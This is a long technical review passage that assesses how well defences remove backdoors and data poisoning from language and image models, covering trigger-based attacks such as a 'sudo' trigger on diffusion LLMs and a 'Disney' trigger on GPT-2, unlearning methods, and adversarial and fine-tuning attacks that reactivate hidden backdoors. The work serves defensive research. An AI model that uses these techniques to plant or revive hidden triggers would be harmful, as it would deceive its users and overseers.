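| Model | Complies with trigger, before removal | Complies without trigger, before removal | Complies with trigger, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 89% | 18% | 5% |
| Dream-7B | 87% | 3% | 4% |

Wang and colleagues attribute LLaDA's 18% to the model's own willingness to comply, not to the backdoor. That is plausible, but they didn't check by running the prompts through an unpoisoned LLaDA-8B. Training on harmful answers might also have weakened the model's refusals with or without the trigger. A compliance rate of about 18% in an unpoisoned LLaDA-8B would support their explanation, while a rate near Dream's 3% would count against it. The test should also include the prompts with "sudo" in front, because the word is a computer command for running something with administrator rights and might affect a clean model's answers too.

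If a clean LLaDA-8B would comply 18% of the time, the treated model, at 5%, refuses more often than a clean one. Most people would welcome that in practice, but the two models would not match. The method's training target also suggests a rate near 18%, because a copy that perfectly imitated the backdoored model's answers to untriggered prompts would comply with them equally often. Measuring compliance without the trigger after removal would show whether the model had become more cautious in general, but Wang and colleagues report that rate only before removal.

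The study's judge, a language model, counts partial and paraphrased versions of the attacker's output as attacks, so rewording can't hide an attack here, although it did with Llama. But the judge counts an empty answer as no attack, and the quality ratings cover only prompts without the trigger, so a treated model that answered triggered prompts badly, or not at all, could get excellent scores. The quality ratings also compare the treated model with the backdoored one instead of a clean one. The average rating barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5, but one Dream-7B model's rating fell from 3.76 to 3.38.

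### How many triggered inputs to test

In several of these settings, the ASR after removal was 0.00 on 100 triggered prompts. That doesn't establish a true rate of zero. If the attack works on a share p of all triggered prompts, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. For p = 3% and n = 100, this is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. A backdoor that works 3% of the time would thus pass the test about once in twenty attempts, so the test can't exclude it at the usual 95% confidence level. The highest rate compatible with no successes is

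p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Triggered inputs tested, with no success | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A success rate of three per cent may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. With a fresh prompt each time, 23 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

A rate of zero can also be suspiciously low. The clean network of Tran and colleagues labeled 8.00% of triggered images "cat". If a treated network had the same underlying rate, the chance that it would label none of 100 such images "cat" would be 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. A tester who saw that result should suspect that the network now avoids the label.

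Comparing two low rates takes many more inputs than bounding one. A tester needs roughly 770 triggered inputs per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a treated model's rate of 3% from a base rate of 1% at the usual 5% significance level. The result applies only to those two models, because testing more inputs doesn't measure variation between training runs.

### The poisoned training examples

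Finding that the treated model no longer gives the attacker's labels on the poisoned examples proves nothing without a retrained model to compare it with, as *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) explains. A model retrained without an entire class will fail on that class, but one retrained without a few random normal images will still classify most of them correctly, because it has learned from similar images. If the original model already got the deleted examples wrong, we can't predict what a retrained model will do with them.

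Whether a clean model should agree with the label on a poisoned example depends on the attack. If an attacker adds a yellow square to a stop sign and labels it "speed limit", a clean model should usually disagree with the label. In a clean-label attack the label is correct, so a clean model should usually agree. A removal method that raises the error on all poisoned examples therefore makes the model less like a clean one when the attack is clean-label.

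### Eight methods tested with all of the poison listed

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods with retrained models on four kinds of poison. Unlike Goel and colleagues, they gave every method the complete list of poisoned examples, so a failure couldn't be due to poison the defender had missed.

| Attack | Poisoned training data | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | 750 to 1,250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with changes of any size | Lower accuracy on all images |
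| Targeted | 750 CIFAR-10 images with small changes | One chosen test image gets the attacker's label |
| Backdoor | Up to 355 film reviews containing the word "Disney" | Reviews with that word get the attacker's answer |
| Gaussian | 1.5% to 2.5% of the images or reviews, with random noise added | None, but the noise leaves a measurable trace |

The image model was ResNet-18, a standard classifier, and the text model was GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. Three of the methods train on the remaining data. One fine-tunes the whole network, another fine-tunes only the last three layers, and the third retrains those layers from scratch. A fourth method adds random noise to each fine-tuning step. Gradient ascent raises the error on the poisoned examples, and NegGrad+ combines it with fine-tuning. The last two methods are Scrub and selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which Goel and colleagues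 also tested. Each method could use up to a tenth of the computation of the original training.

None of the eight methods matched retraining on both accuracy and removal of the poison. Their results varied most against the indiscriminate attack. With 1,250 poisoned images, the poisoned network's accuracy was 69.62%, and a retrained network's was 89.24%. Fine-tuning raised the poisoned network's accuracy to 86.69%, and Scrub raised it to 84.15%. Fine-tuning only the last three layers lowered it to 63.80%, and retraining those layers from scratch lowered it to 43.26%. This is probably because neither method changes the earlier layers, which still processed images the way they had learned to from the poisoned data. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ left the network no more accurate than guessing.

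Scrub recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to this attack, according to figures from Pawelczyk and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it completely failed. It still fell five points short of the retrained network, which is the comparison that matters for the strict standard.

Fine-tuning did little against the targeted attack, but accuracy on ordinary images stayed high, so a tester who checked only ordinary inputs would have passed the model. Gradient ascent was somewhat effective, but it lowered accuracy by well over ten points. Retraining GPT-2's last three layers from scratch reduced its accuracy on ordinary reviews to 0%, because the model could no longer produce usable text.

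Both tests were fairly small. The targeted attack worked on only about 30 of the 100 images that Pawelczyk and colleagues chose, so the other 70 or so can't show whether a method removed anything. The test set held 58 reviews that mention Disney, so even a model that never gave the attacker's answer on them could still give it for 5% of such reviews in general.

### Measuring leftover influence with random noise

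The Gaussian attack is a measuring device rather than a real threat. Before training, the tester adds random noise ξ to some training images, keeps the labels, and stores the noise. After unlearning, the tester takes each original image without the noise and computes g, the direction in which changing the pixels would raise the network's error fastest. The score is

score = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (σ · ‖g‖)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel and ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the inner product. If the network never saw ξ, then g has nothing to do with it, and the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the network trained on ξ, the scores shift away from zero.

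This gives an exact prediction for a clean reference model without the need to train one. Membership inference attacks, the usual privacy tests, often need hundreds of extra models for a comparable baseline. But the tester needs the model's weights to compute g and has to plant the noise before the original training.

Pawelczyk and colleagues report the share of noisy images that the score identifies when the tester accepts 1% false alarms. Perfect unlearning would bring this share down to 1%. These are their results for six methods, with 750 noisy images:

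| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy (%) | Noisy images identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Not given | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 90.2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 90.2 | 2.7 |
| Retraining the last three layers | 88.8 | 2.6 |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0 | 2.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1 | 1.8 |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 87.3 | 1.5 |
| Retraining | 89.9 | 1.0 expected |

Fine-tuning matched the retrained network's accuracy almost exactly but removed none of the trace. Noisy fine-tuning removed the most but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

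The images together give much stronger evidence than any one of them, so a treated network can still be easy to tell from a clean one after a drop from 2.8% to 1.5%. In one run, the average score over the 750 images was 0.346 away from zero before noisy fine-tuning and 0.234 afterwards. For a network that had never seen the noise, the average would have a standard error of 1/√750, or 0.037, so the treated network was more than six standard errors from zero.

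On GPT-2, with noise added to the numerical representations of 1.5% of the reviews, the score identified 11.9% of the altered reviews at a 10% false-alarm rate. After four of the methods, it still identified between 11.7% and 12.1%. With 2.5% of the reviews altered, noisy fine-tuning lowered the share identified from 14.3% to 11.0%, but accuracy was then 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining.

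A simple membership inference attack on the same kind of image network gave nearly every unlearning method a good result. But at a low false-alarm rate, the attack also detected almost nothing in the network before unlearning, when the poison was certainly influencing it. Any test of removal should first be run on the untreated backdoored model, because a good result after unlearning isn't evidence of removal if the test couldn't detect the poison beforehand.

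The Gaussian score is a better test of the strict standard than of safety, since a method could disable a real backdoor and still leave this trace. This may also explain why SSD failed here at every setting tried, although it had removed the white-pixel backdoor for Goel and colleagues. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial. Another possible explanation in the Gaussian case, and a simpler one, is that each image has its own random noise, so there is no shared trigger and probably no small group of weights for SSD to scale down.

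### Why the poison is hard to remove

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. The first is that poisoned images move the model's weights so far that undoing the change may take more steps than a tenth of the training budget allows. They trained a linear classifier on features from a clean ResNet-18 and found that deleting 384 poisoned images shifted the weights much further than deleting 384 random clean ones.

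The second reason is that training on clean data may move the model in the wrong direction. In a linear regression on artificial data, the change needed to undo the poison was almost at right angles to the change produced by training on clean data, so further training on clean data would hardly move the model towards the retrained one. If this holds generally, fine-tuning on trusted data alone will not be enough, and a method has to use the poisoned examples themselves.

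The evidence for the second reason is mixed. It comes from a small linear model and the indiscriminate attack, but fine-tuning on clean data was the most successful method against that attack on the full CIFAR-10 network, where it recovered 87% of the lost accuracy. Unlike a linear model, a deep network can change the features it uses during fine-tuning, which may let clean data undo more of the damage. The second reason fits the targeted and Gaussian results better, because there fine-tuning restored or preserved ordinary accuracy but left the poison's effect largely in place.

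## Adversarial search for triggers, with clean models as controls

In the tests so far, the tester picked the inputs beforehand, including any near-copies of the trigger. A tester can also search for an altered trigger that works by adding a small change to triggered images, checking whether it moves the model towards the attacker's answer, and repeatedly adjusting it.

A tester who has the weights can calculate which pixel changes raise the score of the attacker's answer. A tester who sees only the outputs has to try changes and keep those that help, which can take thousands of queries. A tester with neither can develop the change on similar models and see whether it also works on the model being tested.

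Searches like these also succeed on models that never had a backdoor. Image classifiers are prone to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that cause a wrong answer. A search that makes a treated model classify stop signs as "speed limit" might have worked just as easily on a clean model. The tester therefore needs a base rate for the search, as for the original trigger. This comes from running the search on clean models with the same triggered images, target answer, limit on the size of the change, and number of steps or queries.

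### What the search found in treated and clean models

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu ran this comparison. They poisoned 10% of the training data with each of seven attacks, then applied six defences, each with 5% of the clean data. The search used 1,000 triggered images to find a single change that would work on all of them, and the researchers measured its success on separate test images. No pixel could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the usual 255 brightness steps. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

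| Network and dataset | Clean, full access | Treated, full access | Clean, queries only | Treated, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 14.02 | 40.81 |
| ResNet-18, German traffic signs | 53.33 | 67.14 | 50.87 | 61.81 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 43.60 | 51.04 |
| Average | 61.72 | 79.31 | 41.37 | 53.40 |

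For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the original trigger worked on 17.0% of images after treatment, and the search raised that to 93.9%. The same search reached 85.0% on clean networks, which had no backdoor to recover. Zhu and colleagues present the 77-point rise as evidence that the backdoors were recoverable, but only the 8.9-point difference between treated and clean networks can count as such evidence. On average over the four settings, this difference is 17.6 points with full access and 12.0 with queries.

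Gaps in points are hard to compare when the clean rate is high, since a clean rate of 85% leaves room for at most 15 more, so it helps to compare how often the search failed. On CIFAR-10, it failed on 15.00% of images for clean ResNets and 6.08% for treated ones, a ratio of about 2.5. If those averages held over many networks, the (ε, δ) bound with δ = 0 would require e^ε to be at least that ratio, so ε would be at least 0.90. The same calculation for Tiny ImageNet gives 0.73, although its gap in points is more than three times as large.

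These estimates depend heavily on the clean rate, but the comparison gives only one figure per setting, with no range across clean networks. If the true clean rate on CIFAR-10 were 90%, the implied ε would fall from 0.90 to 0.50. If clean ResNets typically differed from one another by five points, a gap of 8.9 points over a single clean ResNet would not be unusual.

The search's results also depend on the limit on pixel changes. Zhu and colleagues found that the success rate approached 100% on every treated model once they allowed large enough changes. The search would probably succeed on clean models at that limit too, so it could no longer distinguish them from treated ones. A tester should therefore compare treated and clean models at several limits, including some at which the search mostly fails on clean models.

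### Differences between defences

The averages also hide large differences between defences. The next table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over the seven attacks. It adds three defences. i-BAU trains the model against adversarial changes to its inputs, FT-SAM fine-tunes it towards weights where small changes barely affect the error, and FST resets the final layer before fine-tuning.

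| Defence | Original trigger (%) | Full access (%) | Points above clean | Queries only (%) | Points above clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18 | 97.62 | 12.6 | 71.64 | 14.7 |
| Neural attention distillation | 29.04 | 97.16 | 12.2 | 54.04 | −2.9 |
| i-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | −0.2 | 60.29 | 3.3 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 11.0 | 75.10 | 18.1 |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 6.5 | 43.23 | −13.7 |
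| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 11.5 | 55.27 | −1.7 |

For four of the seven attacks, Neural Cleanse did not change the attack success rate (ASR) at all. The models from those attacks still had working backdoors when the adversarial search began, so they raise the average for treated models but provide no evidence about hidden remnants.

The i-BAU result with full access may be unreliable. Its seven rates, one per attack, are identical to the seven the preprint reports for FT-SAM in a different experiment, so one set is probably a copying error. One of the rates is also only 21.78%, while the other six average 95.3%. Without that model, i-BAU would look much like most of the other defences.

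In attacks that used only queries, three of the six defences left models harder to break than clean ones. SAU's models were harder to break by almost 14 points, but SAU trains models to resist small changes, so it would probably make a clean model harder to break too. The margin therefore doesn't show that SAU removed the backdoor more thoroughly. Applying SAU to a clean model would show how much of the resistance comes from SAU itself, but the comparison uses only untreated clean models.

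A failed search is also weak evidence. On one FST model, the query-based search succeeded on only 1.16% of images, while the original trigger on its own succeeded on 5.43%. With full access to the same model, the search succeeded on 98.18%. The low figure came from a poor search, but a tester with only that figure would have passed the model.

In a third version of the experiment, the attacker developed the change on three other treated models and applied it to the target without any queries. Average success ranged from 70.33% to 99.51% across the defences. This test could clearly distinguish treated models from clean ones if changes carried over only to other treated models, but the published comparison with clean models covers only the other two kinds of search. The treated models also all come from the same backdoored network, so they share its ordinary weaknesses. To control for that,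 a tester could treat copies of one clean network with several defences and measure how well a change developed on some copies works on the rest.

Zhu and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The CleanCLIP defence had lowered the average ASR to 26.84%, and a search with full access raised it to 80.46%. Without the corresponding rate for a clean CLIP model, we cannot tell how much of that rise depended on a backdoor.

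### The backdoor existence coefficient

A successful search can exploit an ordinary weakness rather than the backdoor, so it helps to look for the backdoor inside the network as well. Zhu and colleagues do this with a backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), which scores a treated model on a scale from 0 (the clean model) to 1 (the backdoored model).

They first find the neurons in the backdoored model that react most to the trigger. They then run triggered images through the backdoored, treated and clean models and compare the activations of those neurons, layer by layer. The comparison uses centred kernel alignment, a similarity score between 0 and 1 that is high when two networks treat the same images as alike. The coefficient rescales these scores and averages them over the N layers:

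BEC = (1/N) · Σ (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

S_DA is the similarity between the treated and backdoored models, and S_CA is the similarity between the clean and backdoored models. S_AA is the backdoored model's similarity to itself, which is 1. If a layer has an S_DA of 0.8 and an S_CA of 0.5, it contributes (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

The coefficient stayed high in many treated models whose ASR was close to zero. It was especially high for FST, which makes sense because resetting the final layer can cut the backdoor off from the output while leaving earlier layers mostly unchanged. In most attacks, models with a higher coefficient were also easier to break with full access.

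The main difficulty is that the coefficient attributes all similarity beyond the clean model's to the backdoor. A treated model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so it would resemble that model in many ways even if the backdoor were gone. The method also picks neurons at the same positions in all three models. Neuron 37 in a treated model is a modified version of neuron 37 in the backdoored one, but neuron 37 in an independently trained clean model may do something unrelated. This mismatch probably lowers S_CA and raises the coefficient.

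A tester could check for this by computing the same score on images without the trigger, or on neurons that don't react to it. If the treated model scores just as high in those cases, the coefficient mostly measures shared ancestry. An exact purification (EP) model would show how high the score stays after training directly against the backdoor.

The formal guarantee also doesn't cover the coefficient, BEC, because it applies only to probes that use the final model alone, and BEC compares the treated model with the backdoored model it came from. Even a properly retrained network could score above 0 if it started from the same random weights as the backdoored model and ended up slightly more similar to it than other clean networks are.

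Using a single clean model as the zero point doesn't show how much scores normally vary among clean models. Suppose a second clean model has a similarity of 0.6 to the backdoored one in the layer above, where the first had 0.5. The second then scores 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, although it never had a backdoor. A third with a similarity of 0.4 scores −0.2, so the coefficient can fall outside the range of 0 to 1 given in its definition.

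The problem is worst in layers where all networks look alike. If S_CA is 0.95 and S_DA is 0.97, the layer contributes 0.4, but using a different clean model with an S_CA of 0.96 would lower that to 0.25. Scoring a group of clean models against one another would show the normal range, and only a treated model that scored outside it would need explaining.

The correlation with search success doesn't settle the matter either. FT-SAM had one of the lower coefficients, yet its models were the easiest to break with queries, and the search with full access succeeded on 96% of images. Zhu and colleagues suggest that FT-SAM, SAU and i-BAU score low because they resemble adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small changes to its input. Such training could lower both the coefficient and the search's success rate by changing the model's features in general, whether or not it removed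 the backdoor.

### The same search on a newer defence

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, introduced a pruning defence called IMS and tested it with a query-based version of this search. IMS learns which parts of a network to switch off, along with an inverse mask that should do the opposite and keep the backdoor while disabling ordinary classification. The researchers ran the search on German traffic signs for five attacks and two network designs, and repeated it for FT-SAM and SAU, which Zhu and colleagues had already tested. The attacker could make unlimited queries and tailor the change to each image. The averages below follow from the ten results for each defence:

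| Defence | Attacker's answer after the search (%) | Range over ten models (%) | Loss of correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS | 60.4 | 19.1 to 98.2 | 69.0 |
| FT-SAM | 61.1 | 43.8 to 94.5 | 64.7 |
| SAU | 40.3 | 0.4 to 70.7 | 66.8 |

The last column shows the drop in accuracy on the altered images, as a share of the original model's accuracy on clean images. SAU does much better than IMS at avoiding the attacker's answer but hardly better on this measure, because the search pushed many of SAU's images into some other wrong class. Dunnett and colleagues point out that SAU prevents the intended error more often than it prevents errors altogether.

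IMS kept the success rate below 50% in four of the ten cases (half, according to the paper's text). Whether that is good depends on how a clean network would have done, and the researchers didn't run the search on any. The nearest available figure is the 50.87% that Zhu and colleagues measured on clean ResNets for the same dataset. The ResNets in the newer experiment averaged 62.9% for IMS, 62.1% for FT-SAM and 39.9% for SAU, which would put the first two above a clean network and SAU below it. This comparison is rough because the newer search allowed more queries and a separate change for each image, both of which should also make clean networks easier to break.

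One SAU model gave the attacker's answer on 0.41% of images. If the search succeeds on about half of the images for a clean network, that model also differs from a clean one, though in the safe direction.

### Slightly altered inputs after ordinary unlearning

Small changes to an input can also separate unlearned from retrained models when there was never any poison. Hsu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, had several methods forget 2,000 ordinary images, half of one class, and retrained a network without them. They then made 100 slightly altered copies of each forgotten image and ran the same copies through both networks. For an image x with label y and altered copies x′, they define residual knowledge as

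r = Pr[unlearned model gives y for x′] / Pr[retrained model gives y for x′]

A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model still recognises versions of the forgotten image that the retrained one does not. When the images were altered with random noise, plain fine-tuning left the ratio nearly as high as in the original network. Gradient ascent and selective synaptic dampening (SSD) pushed it below 1 even without noise, because they had damaged recognition of the forgotten images too much. SSD's error on those images was 66.45%, compared with 9.47% after retraining.

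The most useful case here comes from a smaller experiment with 200 training images in each of five classes. One method, which approximates the network with a linear model to estimate what retraining would do, came close to the retrained network on unaltered inputs. Its error on the forgotten images was 7.00%, compared with 8.33% for the retrained network, and its test accuracy was 95.37%, compared with 94.80%. But with noise added, its ratio stayed above 1.

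A stronger search did not always separate the models better. In the small experiment, most methods had ratios above 1 with random noise or a one-step adversarial change. With a ten-step change, the ratios for several methods, including plain fine-tuning, moved close to 1, perhaps partly because the researchers designed the adversarial changes against the unlearned model and then reused them on the retrained one. Such changes usually work best on the model they were made for, which lowers the ratio's numerator more than its denominator. Designing changes against each model and testing them on both would remove this bias.

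Averaging the ratio over images can also mislead. If a retrained network recognises 1 of 100 copies of an image and the unlearned network recognises 50, that image has a ratio of 50. If 99 other images each have a ratio of 1, the average is 1.49, which looks like a general difference even though only one image differs.

The experiment also lacks a comparison between two retrained networks. Hsu and colleagues set the retrained network's ratio at 1 by definition, which compares the network with itself. They report that more than 7% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images still showed residual knowledge at a perturbation size of about 0.03. But retrained networks misclassified 9.47% of the unaltered images. If two of them shared half of those errors, each would be right where the other was wrong on about 4.7% of the images, so it is unclear how much of the 7% is a trace of the forgotten data.

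Their own mathematics is a reason to expect such differences. They treat inputs as points on a sphere and use a theorem about high-dimensional geometry: if two models disagree on at least half of the sphere, the share of points farther than a distance τ from any disagreement is at most

√(π/8) · e^(−(d − 1)τ²/2)

where d is the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so for τ = 0.03 the limit is about 16%, and at least 84% of the points lie within 0.03 of an input on which the models disagree. Disagreement on half of the sphere is a strong assumption, though less so than it sounds, because most points on it look like noise rather than photographs. More importantly, this step doesn't depend on how either model was made. It applies to two retrained networks as much as to an unlearned and a retrained one, so finding a nearby input that separates them can't by itself show that one of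 them remembers anything.

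## Fine-tuning probes: does the backdoor come back faster than a clean model learns it?

In a fine-tuning probe, the tester trains the model a little further, usually on a few triggered examples with the attacker's label, and measures how quickly the attack success rate (ASR) rises. The (ε, δ) guarantee extends to further training, so treated and clean models whose distributions are nearly the same would learn the backdoor at nearly the same rate.

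A rise in ASR during fine-tuning is by itself weak evidence that part of the backdoor remains, because almost any model can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples. The rise can point to a remnant only if the treated model learns the backdoor from fewer examples, or in fewer steps, than a clean reference model.

The best-known study of this kind is by Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They justify their probe by claiming that a clean model can't learn a backdoor, but their appendix contradicts this. They say there that when the trigger is a small patch, as few as ten poisoned images among a thousand would significantly raise the attack success rate of a clean CIFAR-10 network, so they used fewer.

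### Five epochs on a thousand images

For each of four attacks, Min and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on the result for 100 epochs. They applied several removal methods and then retuned every model for five epochs on 1,000 training images, all clean except for a few poisoned ones. There were five for BadNets (a small checkerboard in the corner), one for Blended (faint noise over the whole picture), ten for SSBA (a pattern that differs from image to image) and two for a clean-label attack.

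They retuned a clean network in the same way, as well as an exact purification (EP) model, which had learned the correct labels for images with the real trigger. The table shows ASR in per cent, and each model's average is taken over its four results.

| Model | Average before retuning | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | Clean-label after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
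| Clean | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| EP | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5 | 100.0 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 | 83.9 |
| i-BAU | 2.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 | 87.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100.0 | 92.1 |

(BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains against the reconstruction. The other four defences have come up already.)

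Before retuning, average attack success rate (ASR) did not distinguish the defended models from the clean network, and FST's was as low as the clean network's. After retuning, the defended models' average ASR was far higher. With the Blended attack, a single poisoned image, seen once in each of the five epochs, raised the i-BAU model's ASR from 5.8% to 100%, while the same image raised the clean network's from 0.9% to 8.1%.

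Min and colleagues summarize the recovery as about 82% for adversarial neuron pruning and 85% for FST. Those figures match averages over several networks and datasets, so they differ from the 83.9% and 93.9% in the table.

This probe separates treated from clean models far better than the adversarial search by Zhu and colleagues did. If we again assume that the averages would hold over many networks and that δ = 0, the pruned models require an ε of at least ln(83.9/2.7), or about 3.4. The i-BAU models, judged by how often the attack fails, require at least about 4.1. The search gave 0.90 for the same architecture and dataset.

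The recovery was less universal than the paper's text suggests, though. On ResNet-50, i-BAU models reached only 17.9% for BadNets and 23.7% for the clean-label attack, compared with about 4% for a clean network. On a DenseNet, FT-SAM reached 12.2% for the clean-label attack, compared with 4.4% for the clean network. With only 1% of the data poisoned by Blended, the pruned model went from 0.3% to 0.8% after retuning, below the clean network's 2.8%, so the probe showed no sign of a remnant. In the same setting, FST went from 0.0% to 99.9%.

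That 2.8% also gives a rough idea of how noisy the probe is. It appears to come from the same clean network as the 8.1% in the table, since the accuracy and the ASRs before retuning are identical, and the paper lists the same retuning settings for both. Each figure is an average over three runs. If one clean network can score 2.8% or 8.1% on the same test, differences of a few points between models mean very little, but the gaps of 50 points or more are too large to be explained by this noise.

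The clean network received no treatment before retuning, so the results can't rule out that pruning or fine-tuning makes any network learn a new association faster. Testing a clean network that had been treated the same way would settle this. Faster learning from treatment alone could hardly explain I-BAU's jump to 100% from one image, but a treated clean network might well have gone above 2.7%.

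### What exact purification shows

EP's results matter for two reasons, and they pull in different directions.

EP starts from the backdoored weights, like every other treated model, yet it relearns the backdoor no faster than the clean network learns it. This is evidence that fast relearning doesn't merely reflect shared starting weights, as the backdoor existence coefficient could. The networks that fail must therefore have kept something more specific than a shared starting point.

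But EP also passes, although it once had the backdoor, and the test uses the same trigger it was trained against. Min and colleagues added the real trigger to 10% of the tuning images, left the labels correct and fine-tuned for 20 epochs. A handful of contrary examples then had to overcome that training, which a clean network never had. So although both networks can reach about 2%, the clean one has no backdoor to bring back, while the EP network may still have the old association beneath a stronger new one.

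A tester could try to tell these apart by increasing the amount of poisoned data until the clean network starts to learn the backdoor, then checking whether EP starts to learn it at the same amount. The tester could also fine-tune with a variant of the trigger that EP never saw, such as a larger checkerboard in a different corner. Min and colleagues report neither test.

EP models also differ from clean ones on a much simpler measure, accuracy on ordinary images. Before retuning, they averaged 93.5% on CIFAR-10, against 95.1% for the clean network, and 70.8% on Tiny ImageNet, against 73.9%. Part of that gap is probably a side effect of fine-tuning on little data, but it still shows that passing the probe doesn't make a model indistinguishable from a clean one.

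### Paths between weights

Why does EP resist retuning when the others don't? Min and colleagues looked at the networks that lie between the backdoored model and each treated one. They mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions,

W(t) = (1 − t) · W_backdoored + t · W_treated

and measured ASR at each t. At t = 0 this is the backdoored network and at t = 1 the treated one.

For the ordinary defences, ASR rose above 20% somewhere in the half of the path nearer the backdoored model. For EP, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. Min and colleagues conclude that the ordinary defences stop too early, when ASR is low but the model is still close enough to the backdoored one for a short retuning run to restore the backdoor.

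This fits the retuning results, but the analysis has no clean baseline. A path to an independently trained clean network would be hard to interpret anyway, because interpolating between two unrelated networks usually produces one that can barely classify anything, and such a network also has a low ASR.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, drew similar paths from an original network to one retrained without some of its data. Accuracy collapsed in between, even though both runs had started from the same random weights. For the defences, however, Min and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy on clean images anywhere along the path. Anyone who kept the backdoored model could therefore use the path to tell a treated network from a retrained one, and this probably works for EP as well. This comparison falls outside the (ε, δ) guarantee, but it shows how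 far the treated networks are from having been retrained from scratch.

### Path-aware minimisation

Min and colleagues turned the path analysis into a defence, path-aware minimisation (PAM). It begins with triggered images that BTI-DBF has reconstructed, gives them correct labels and adds clean images. At each step, PAM moves temporarily from the current weights W a distance ρ towards the backdoored weights W₀:

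W′ = W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

The method computes the gradient at W′, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies the update to the current weights, W. The updates therefore keep correcting the backdoor even when it is barely detectable at W.

On the ResNet-18 with 5% poison, ASR rose only from 2.2% to 4.6% after retuning, while it reached more than 80% for every ordinary defence. Combining BTI-DBF's images with FT-SAM's general flattening of the error still left ASR above 92% after retuning for all four attacks, so the direction towards the backdoored model seems to matter.

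The paper's text says that ASR after retuning averaged under 4.5% on all three datasets, but its tables give 5.0% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. For SSBA on Tiny ImageNet, ASR was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% for a clean network. Despite the low averages, results on ResNet-18 varied by attack. ASR with PAM was higher than the clean network's for three attacks (8.3% against 1.3% for the clean-label attack) and much lower for Blended.

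The size of ρ controls where PAM ends up. These are the results for Blended, with the clean network added for comparison:

| Model | Accuracy before retuning (%) | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAM, ρ = 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| PAM, ρ = 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| PAM, ρ = 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| PAM, ρ = 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| PAM, ρ = 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
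| Clean network | 95.07 | 0.90 | 8.12 |

Setting ρ = 0.9 gives the lowest ASR after retuning, but ρ = 0.3 comes closest to the clean network's 8.12%. Larger values push ASR below that figure and reduce accuracy more. The exact ρ at which the two networks match is uncertain because the clean figure is noisy. Min and colleagues choose ρ by watching clean accuracy, which a defender can do without knowing the trigger. On Tiny ImageNet, PAM's accuracy before retuning was 68.2%, more than five points below the clean network's.

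*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), a newer proposal, explicitly aims to make relearning slow. One step repeatedly blends the current weights with freshly drawn random ones, moving the network back towards an untrained state. This may well make forgotten material harder to recover, but a retrained model wouldn't show the maximum delay. Training for a good score on the probe also makes that score weaker evidence about anything else.

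### From retuned weights to altered inputs

An attacker who can only send inputs to a model can't retune it. Min and colleagues therefore devised a second test, the query-based reactivation attack, which tries to reproduce the effect of retuning by changing the input image.

They first retune a copy of the treated model as above, so that the backdoor works again. They then train a small network to change each image by at most 16 brightness steps out of 255, so that the treated model's output on the changed image matches the retuned model's output on the original. If this succeeds, the attacker can add the change to a triggered image and get the backdoor's answer from the treated model.

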